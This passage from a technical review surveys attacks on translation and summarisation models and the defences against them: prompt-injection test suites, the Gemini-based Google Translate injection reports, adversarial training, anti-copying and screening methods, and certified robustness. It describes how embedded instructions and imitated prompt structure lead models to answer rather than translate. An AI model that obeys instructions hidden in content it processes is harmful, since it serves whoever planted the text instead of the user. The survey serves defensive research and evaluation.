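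In some cases larger models were easier to mislead. When translating from English to German or French, the GPT-3 and InstructGPT models did best at a middle size and much worse at the largest. Two later models of that largest size reversed this trend, so size alone doesn't determine the result. For Llama 2, adding one example translation to the prompt removed most of the decline with size.

### Counting answers and translations

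Miceli-Barone and Sun's *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024) extended the test to every language pair in that year's WMT competition, an annual comparison of translation systems. They used GPT-4o mini to classify each output as a translation, an answer or something else. They also checked for a question mark, and used chrF to see whether the output was closer to a correct translation than to a list of possible answers. The general models included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B. The "other" group contains systems with different or unknown designs. All columns except the first give figures for questions with an added instruction to answer.

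| System | Translated, no instruction | Translated | Answered | Question mark | Closer to translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 92% | 48% | 46% | 62% | 63% |
| Language models tuned for translation | 93% | 65% | 26% | 95% | 74% |
| Other competition entries | 62% | 40% | 22% | 72% | 72% |
| Online translation services | 91% | 76% | 14% | 94% | 98% |

General language models were the most likely to answer rather than translate, even though they translated ordinary questions as well as the tuned models did. Tuning for translation seems to make a model less responsive to instructions of any kind. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* found that a version of Tower tended to ignore style guidelines in its prompt. This is inconvenient for users but may help against this attack.

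The measures disagree too much for the exact rates to mean much. The judge classified 26% of the tuned models' outputs as answers, but 95% of the outputs ended with a question mark, so at least 21% were classified as answers despite ending with one. Many of those were probably translations. The judge also found answers in 6% or 7% of outputs when nobody had asked for one. Miceli-Barone and Sun combine several measures into an average rate of successful attacks. For the online services, this rate was 0.26 on plain questions and 0.20 with the added instruction, which, taken literally, would mean that the attack made these services safer.

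Other versions of the attack imitate the structure of a prompt. In one, the text contains a sentence and its translation, followed by a request to answer a new question, as if the translation task were over. When Miceli-Barone and Sun put this in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, and added an example question and answer, the general models answered the question only 22% of the time, but they also translated it only 47% of the time. Most of the remaining outputs were neither answers nor translations. The attack would therefore seem weak if judged by how often the models answered, but strong if judged by how often they failed to translate.

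English also has a less consistent effect here than in the earlier study. Among the Czech-to-Ukrainian and Japanese-to-Chinese systems, general models answered 23 percentage points less often when the plain instruction and the question were in English than when they were in the source language.

### From competition entries to Google Translate

Online services did best in the 2024 test, but at least one has since changed its design. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, Google moved its translation service to its Gemini language models in December 2025. Users then found that the service sometimes answered a question entered in Chinese if they added a line in English asking for an answer. *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication on 7 February 2026 in which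 the service answered one of the questions about half the time.

These tests were informal, and several commenters on the post couldn't reproduce the results or could do so only on a desktop computer, possibly because their requests went to different models. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported that the problem affected the service's Advanced mode and that switching to Classic mode avoided it.

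A user who asks Google Translate a question and gets an answer has harmed nobody, and may have wanted the answer. Legitimate instructions are also becoming harder to distinguish from attacks, because some developers now train translation systems to follow instructions. *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) describes a system that a language-model judge scores separately for following instructions and for translation quality. From Czech to German, 96.5% of its outputs passed on instructions and 86.7% on quality. Such a system has to follow the user's instructions about a text and ignore instructions inside the text, although both may arrive in the same input.

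The danger is greater when the instruction comes from someone other than the user. Google's definition of prompt injection includes the case where an attacker shares content with a user, who passes it to the model without realising what it contains. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* mentions that emails, documents and calendar invitations can contain such instructions, and people commonly ask language models to summarise all three.

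An attack's success is harder to measure for a summary than for a translation. A translator that leaves out an embedded instruction has made an error, but a summariser may be right to leave it out, or to report that the text contains one. Checking for a question mark or measuring word overlap can't distinguish these cases from a summary that has followed the instruction. The evaluator needs to know what the attacker wanted, such as a false claim or a missing warning, and check for that outcome over repeated samples.

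## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which a developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct output for each altered input. Every training step has an inner attack and an outer fit. In the inner attack, the model's parameters $\theta$ stay fixed while the program edits the input $x$ to raise the log-loss of the correct translation $y$. In the outer fit, the edited input stays fixed while the program adjusts $\theta$ to lower that loss. As a single problem, this is

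$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} -\log P_\theta(y \mid x')\Big]$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use.

The inner attack has to run again for every batch of sentences, because an input that fooled the model before an update may not fool it afterwards. A thorough search would make training far too slow. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore use a single gradient to choose one edit for every word, and training still takes three times as long as usual. Michel and colleagues choose three edits per sentence in the same way and report that training takes less than twice as long as usual.

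Some researchers doubt that translation models need much defending. In *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) found that translations changed in proportion to the change in the input, even under the best attacks they tried, which they interpret as robustness. But a proportional change can still be harmful, since a one-word edit to the input can change a single item in the translation from 39°C to 22°C.

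Michel and colleagues train on a mixture of clean and adversarial text. Their loss is

$$L'(x, y) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{NLL}(x, y) + \alpha\,\text{NLL}(x', y)$$

where NLL (negative log-likelihood) is the ordinary log-loss and $\alpha$ is the weight on the adversarial input. If the log-loss is 2.0 on the clean sentence and 6.0 on the altered one, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a combined loss of 4.0. With $\alpha = 1$, the model never sees clean text. Both terms use the same translation $y$, so the formula assumes that $y$ is still correct after the edit.

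### Training on guided edits

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their French-to-English translator on several kinds of altered text and tested each version on all of them. In the table, natural errors are misspellings that people have made, keyboard errors replace a character with its neighbour on the keyboard, and scrambled words have their letters in random order. Random and guided edits use the same four kinds of character edit as before. The figures are BLEU scores, so higher means better translations.

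| Trained on | Clean | Natural | Keyboard | Scrambled | Random edits | Guided edits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 | 14.30 |
| Natural errors | 26.35 | 33.23 | 11.16 | 5.32 | 8.28 | 6.65 | 15.16 |
| Natural, keyboard and scrambled | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 | 25.20 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 | 22.92 |
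| Guided edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 | 27.40 |
| Guided, natural and scrambled | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 | 32.30 |

(The paper prints an average of 15.95 for the first row, but the six scores in that row average 14.30.)

Training on guided edits raised the score under a guided attack from 5.36 to 31.94 and lowered the score on clean text by only 0.39 points. The clean score didn't change in German and fell by 0.91 points in Czech. Ebrahimi and colleagues had to include clean sentences in the training data to keep the clean scores that high.

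Training on guided edits also prepared the model for random ones. It scored 32.72 on random edits, slightly better than the model trained on them, which scored only 13.60 under a guided attack. The guided-attack comparison is a little unfair, though, because Ebrahimi and colleagues did not start from the same text for every model. For the models trained on random edits or other kinds of noise alone, they added the guided edits to text that already contained the training noise. For the models in the first row and the last two rows, they started from clean text.

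Robustness to unfamiliar noise varied. The model trained on guided edits handled keyboard errors well, presumably because they are a special case of replacing characters, but scrambled words lowered its score to 7.78. The model trained on the mixture in the last row had the best average in all three languages. Its training data included natural errors, scrambled words and guided edits, and random edits are similar to guided ones. Keyboard errors were the least familiar noise for this model, and it scored slightly lower on them than the model trained on guided edits alone. These results show that one model can learn to handle several kinds of noise without losing quality on clean text, but not that it can handle a new kind.

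All of these tests use untargeted attacks, although Ebrahimi and colleagues argue in the same paper for judging attacks by specific goals. They don't report whether adversarial training makes it harder to remove or replace a chosen word.

### When the edit changes the meaning

Adversarial training can teach a model mistakes if the edits change the input's meaning. In an example from Michel and colleagues, an unrestricted attack replaces the first word of "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (why do this?) with "construisant" (building). If the training data still gives "Why do this?" as the correct translation, the model learns to translate "construisant" as "why", or to ignore it.

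Michel and colleagues compared training word-level LSTM translators on unrestricted replacements with training them on character swaps, which mostly preserve meaning. They tested the translators with character swaps in up to three words and measured damage as the relative fall in chrF, so lower numbers are better.

| Trained on | Czech, clean chrF | Czech, damage | French, clean chrF | French, damage |
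|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 44.21 | 24.1% | 55.67 | 23.6% |
| Unrestricted edits, $\alpha = 1$ | 41.38 | 26.0% | 53.39 | 25.7% |
| Unrestricted edits, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 43.68 | 26.5% | 55.55 | 24.9% |
| Character swaps, $\alpha = 1$ | 43.74 | 16.5% | 55.60 | 15.7% |
| Character swaps, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 44.57 | 20.4% | 55.88 | 16.1% |

For Czech, training only on swaps cut the damage from 24.1% to 16.5% and lowered quality on clean text by about half a point. Training only on unrestricted edits raised the damage to 26.0% and lowered clean-text quality by almost three points. Giving clean sentences half the weight restored most of the lost quality, but the model was still slightly easier to attack than one without a defence.

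The damage figures favour the models trained on swaps, because the test attack also swaps characters. A model trained on unrestricted edits might do better against unrestricted attacks, which this test doesn't cover. The scores on clean text don't depend on the test attack, so they are better evidence that invalid examples do harm.

The benefit of swaps may also be specific to word-level models. Such a model receives only an unknown-word marker for each misspelled word, so training on swaps mostly teaches it to translate sentences with missing words. Michel and colleagues compare training with $\alpha = 1$ to word dropout, which hides random words during training.

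### Mistakes in the decoder's own text

A decoder that has always seen the correct preceding words in training gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, such as a wrong word caused by an altered input. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey deal with this in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs* by altering the preceding words in the translation as well as the source sentence. With $x'$ for the altered source and $z'$ for the altered preceding words, they add the loss

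$$L_{\text{robust}} = -\log P(y \mid x', z')$$

to the usual one. The decoder still has to predict the correct translation $y$, so it learns to produce the right word after a wrong one.

The changes to the translation should resemble the mistakes that the altered source would cause. The method therefore favours positions that the model links to altered source words through its attention weights. If $M_{ij}$ is the weight between source word $i$ and translated word $j$, the probability of choosing position $j$ is

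$$P(j) = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} M_{ij}}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in C} M_{ik}}$$

where $C$ is the set of altered source words. Suppose one source word has changed, and its weights for three translated words are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. The method then chooses those positions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

Cheng, Jiang and Macherey wanted this defence to improve translations of ordinary text as well as make the model robust to small changes in the input. On ordinary text, BLEU rose by 1.8 to 2.8 points over a standard Transformer across five Chinese-to-English test sets. For English to German, it rose by 1.0 point with a smaller model and 1.6 with a larger one. They report that generating the altered text adds at most 20% to the training time.

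Most of the improvement came from altering the translation, on the decoder's side. On the Chinese validation set, a model trained jointly with the language models that suggest replacement words scored 45.08. Altering the source as well raised the score to 45.23, altering the translation instead raised it to 46.26, and altering both raised it to 46.95. These scores are on clean text, so they don't show which alteration protects more against an attack.

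To test robustness, the researchers replaced random source words with words that have similar embeddings and kept the most fluent of 100 versions of each sentence. With 15% of the words replaced, the standard model's score fell from 44.59 to 35.71, and the new model's fell from 46.95 to 39.89. In one example, replacing one Chinese word for "close" with another made the standard model write "the two countries" instead of naming China and Russia, while the new model still named both.

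They also measured how stable each model's translations were by comparing them before and after the replacements. With 15% of the words replaced, the BLEU score between the two versions was 52.5 for the standard model and 60.7 for the new one. However, stability is only desirable when the replacement is a synonym. The translator that gave the same Chinese sentence for "win" and "lost" was stable, but its translation should have changed.

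### Training summarisers to be faithful

*Precisely the Point* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), which shares several authors with FRSUM, uses adversarial training mainly to make summaries more accurate and informative, rather than to stop an attacker. Its method, AdvSeq, trains a model on inputs altered in two ways. The first shifts the embeddings of the article and the summary slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The shifted embeddings needn't match real words, because nobody has to type them. The second replaces the most influential words in the article with words that have similar embeddings.

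AdvSeq doesn't use the log-loss of the reference summary for these inputs. Instead, it compares the model's predictions before and after the change. If $p_i$ is the probability of word $i$ given the clean article, and $q_i$ its probability given the altered one, the loss at each position is

$$D = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This loss is the symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. If two words have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 before the change and 0.6 and 0.4 after it, the loss is 0.20. A good summary can take many forms, so it makes sense to preserve all the model's word probabilities instead of rewarding only the reference wording.

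The divergence loss matters more than the altered inputs. On XSum, shifting the embeddings and training with this loss raised the ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest shared word sequence, from 36.88 to 37.81. Shifting the embeddings without the loss raised it only to 36.89.

The effect on accuracy is less clear. The table shows two automatic measures: QuestEval, which is based on generating and answering questions about the texts, and FactCC, which estimates whether the article supports the summary.

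| Model | XSum, QuestEval | XSum, FactCC | CNN/DailyMail, QuestEval | CNN/DailyMail, FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 45.89 | 23.64 | 51.15 | 76.09 |
| BART with AdvSeq | 47.61 | 24.67 | 51.50 | 72.43 |

On CNN/DailyMail, AdvSeq helped according to one of the two measures but not the other. Wu and colleagues prefer QuestEval because earlier research found that it matches human judgment better. In their human evaluation of 100 XSum summaries, raters found the AdvSeq version more faithful than BART's in 27% of cases and less faithful in 19.5%. With such a small sample, the difference could be due to chance. AdvSeq needs about four times the computation per batch and 1.7 times the memory.

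One of the paper's examples also shows how easily a researcher can overlook a change of meaning. An article says that an aeroplane suffered engine failure and that the pilot's skill resulted in "no injuries". After edits changed "aeroplane" to "aeroplanes" and "no injuries" to "no accident", BART wrote that two aeroplanes had crashed and that one had landed safely on its roof. Wu and colleagues say that the edits don't alter the meaning, but the new text mentions more than one aeroplane, so the plural in BART's output is a fair reading. BART did invent the landing on the roof.

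### Trading quality for less bias

*AdvSumm* applies adversarial training to a different problem, which is bias in summaries. A summariser may, for example, give a footballer the wrong nationality because of his name. The method leaves the article alone and alters the encoder's output $e$, the list of numbers from which the decoder writes the summary:

$$e' = e + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\right)$$

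Every number moves by the same amount, $\epsilon$, in the direction that raises the loss. For example, at a strength of $\epsilon = 0.01$, the numbers 0.50 and −0.20, with gradients of 3.0 and −0.01, become 0.51 and −0.21. The encoder and decoder then learn to produce the reference summary from the altered numbers.

The nationality test uses articles in which researchers have changed people's names but not the rest of their biographies. BART gave a nationality that contradicted the article in 5.61% of summaries. AdvSumm lowered this to 1.76%, while adding paraphrased articles to the training data lowered it only to 3.96%. However, AdvSumm also reduced single-word ROUGE from 43.45 to 40.02.

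A developer could have done better by choosing Flan-T5 than by applying AdvSumm to BART. Without any adversarial training, Flan-T5 contradicted the article in 0.76% of cases and had a ROUGE score of 39.99, almost the same as BART's with AdvSumm. Applying AdvSumm to Flan-T5 lowered the error rate only to 0.72% and reduced its ROUGE score by two points.

A second test checks for political slant in summaries of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news. It adds up the emotional intensity of the words in each summary, and a lower total is meant to indicate more neutral language. The table gives the results for Flan-T5.

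| Strength $\epsilon$ | ROUGE | Emotional intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.81 | 3.26 |
| 0.001 | 44.38 | 2.75 |
| 0.01 | 41.07 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 14.52 | 0.45 |

The paper uses a strength of 0.01 as the best compromise. But the measure adds up words, so it also favours summaries that are short or contain little information. The model in the last row has the lowest intensity, although its ROUGE score suggests that its summaries are nearly useless. A neutral tone doesn't guarantee accuracy. When summarising an article about a church shooting in Texas, AdvSumm added three wounded people whom the article doesn't mention.

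AdvSumm also needs a separate encoder, and many current language models don't have one. The paper leaves that adaptation to future work.

### Misleading a copier

Wallace and colleagues designed a defence against their own method of copying a translation service. It returns slightly different translations from the ones the service would normally give, choosing them to spoil the copier's training. When the copier trains on a translation $y$, it produces a gradient $g$, which determines how the copy's parameters change. The service looks for an alternative translation $\tilde{y}$ that is nearly as good but has a gradient $\tilde{g}$ in a very different direction. It therefore tries to make

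$$\cos(g, \tilde{g}) = \frac{g \cdot \tilde{g}}{\|g\|\,\|\tilde{g}\|}$$

as small as possible. The service can't see the copier's parameters, so it estimates the gradients with ten saved versions of a translation model of its own.

For each request, the service generates 100 alternative translations and discards those whose BLEU score against the original translation falls below a threshold. It returns the remaining alternative whose gradient direction differs most from the original's. If no alternative passes the threshold, or the difference in direction is small, the service returns the original translation. It did so 62% to 73% of the time. The changes are usually minor. For a German sentence about similar rooms elsewhere in the country, one alternative began with "some other places", and another began with "another place", which wrongly turns the plural into a singular.

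Wallace and colleagues tested this on their own German-to-English translator. In one setting, the service's score fell from 34.6 to 33.8 BLEU, and the copy's fell from 34.5 to 32.7. The service lost 0.8 points of quality, but its lead over the copy grew from 0.1 to 1.1. It also had to generate 100 translations for each request and compute their gradients.

The defence also made attacks transfer less often. Without it, 38% of the nonsense attacks that worked on the copy also worked on the service. The rate fell to 32.5% with a BLEU threshold of 90 and to 27% with a threshold of 70. The rate probably can't reach zero, since 11.5% of attacks transferred even between two models trained on separate halves of the data. If that is the minimum, the defence removed between a fifth and two fifths of the extra risk from copying.

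Simpler measures can slow down someone trying to copy a model. A service can limit the number of free queries or look for users who send unusual queries, although some honest users send them too. It can also return deliberate mistakes for a few inputs and check whether a suspected copy repeats them. This only helps to prove the copying afterwards, and further training of the copy can remove the evidence.

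### Cleaning and screening the input

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and correct the text, for example with a spell checker, before it reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues expected a spell checker to undo character swaps easily, but Ebrahimi and colleagues cite Belinkov and Bisk's finding that the best translation systems of the time remained vulnerable even after spell checking. A checker can choose the wrong correction for a badly damaged word or change an unusual name that was already right. It also finds no misspellings to correct in an attack made entirely of real words, such as the one that replaced "working group" with "working Players".

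Screening rejects suspicious inputs instead of correcting them. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a language model could detect their nonsense attacks because the inputs are ungrammatical. Such a filter would measure perplexity, which TransFool's fluency term already lowers, so TransFool's sentences would probably be harder to catch than Seq2Sick's. A stricter filter would catch more of them but also reject more genuine messages with typos or slang. An embedded instruction to answer a question instead of translating it is fluent text, so a perplexity filter would probably let it through.

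### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence can look for a way around it. Of the defences described here, only the adversarial training by Ebrahimi and colleagues and by Michel and colleagues was tested against anything close to this. The test attacks followed gradients, apparently those of the defended model, but used only the kinds of edit that the model had been trained on. An attacker who knew that the French translator had trained on guided edits could scramble the words instead. This would work well, since the translator scored only 7.78 on scrambled text, although a reader would notice the scrambling.

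Cheng, Jiang and Macherey tested random replacements, and the AdvSumm experiments involved no attacker. Wu and colleagues tested AdvSeq with an attack that swaps influential words for similar ones, and models trained with AdvSeq generally lost the least quality. Their description doesn't make clear whether they ran the attack afresh on each defended model. The copier in Wallace and colleagues' experiment trained in the usual way and did not try to filter out misleading translations.

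In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) note that new, stronger attacks often defeated defences for image classifiers that had seemed to work. They propose a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can push the error rate above a certain value. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, they proved that changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could not raise the error rate above 35%. The proof covers attacks within that limit that nobody has invented yet, but 35% is a high error rate for such an easy task.

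### Guarantees for generated text

Certificates for text classifiers often use randomised smoothing. The developer makes many random variations of the input, classifies each one, and takes the most common label. In *CERT-ED* (2024), the variations come from deleting random tokens. *CluCERT* (2025) describes a method that masks random words and replaces them with similar ones. In both cases, the final label is

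$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(T(x)) = c\big)$$

where $f$ is the original classifier and $T(x)$ is a random variation of the input.

A simplified argument for replaced words shows why deletion can give a guarantee. Suppose each word has a 90% chance of deletion, and an attacker replaces one word. In 90% of the variations, the altered word is gone and the classifier sees exactly what it would have seen before. No label can therefore gain or lose more than 10 percentage points. With three replaced words, all three are gone in $0.9^3$, or 72.9%, of the variations, so the maximum shift is 27.1 points. If "positive" started with 75% of the votes and "neutral" with 20%, the worst case is 47.9% to 47.1%, and "positive" still wins. With four replaced words, it might lose. (In practice, the developer estimates the percentages from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of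 certainty.)

This doesn't carry over directly to a translator. A classifier may recognise a positive review from a tenth of its words, but a translator can't translate words it never receives. Deleting only 10% of the words would do less harm to the translation, but a replaced word would then survive in 90% of the variations and could shift the votes by 90 percentage points, which is too much for a useful guarantee.

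Voting also works poorly for translation, because a hundred variations of a sentence may produce a hundred different translations, each with one vote, even if most of them are correct. A developer could sort the outputs into a few classes, such as those with and without a threat, and count the votes for each class. The guarantee would then cover only that distinction and would depend on the person or program that sorts the outputs. The system would still need a way to choose which translation to show.

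The existing proofs for models with generated outputs mostly cover only changes to images, which avoids the difficulty of handling changes to text. Wang and colleagues proved their limit on output length for a small model that reads handwritten digits. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to much larger models that generate text from images and prompts. For images, a developer can add Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel by a small random amount. The paper describes finding a suitable kind of noise for text prompts as an open problem, because text has no direct equivalent.
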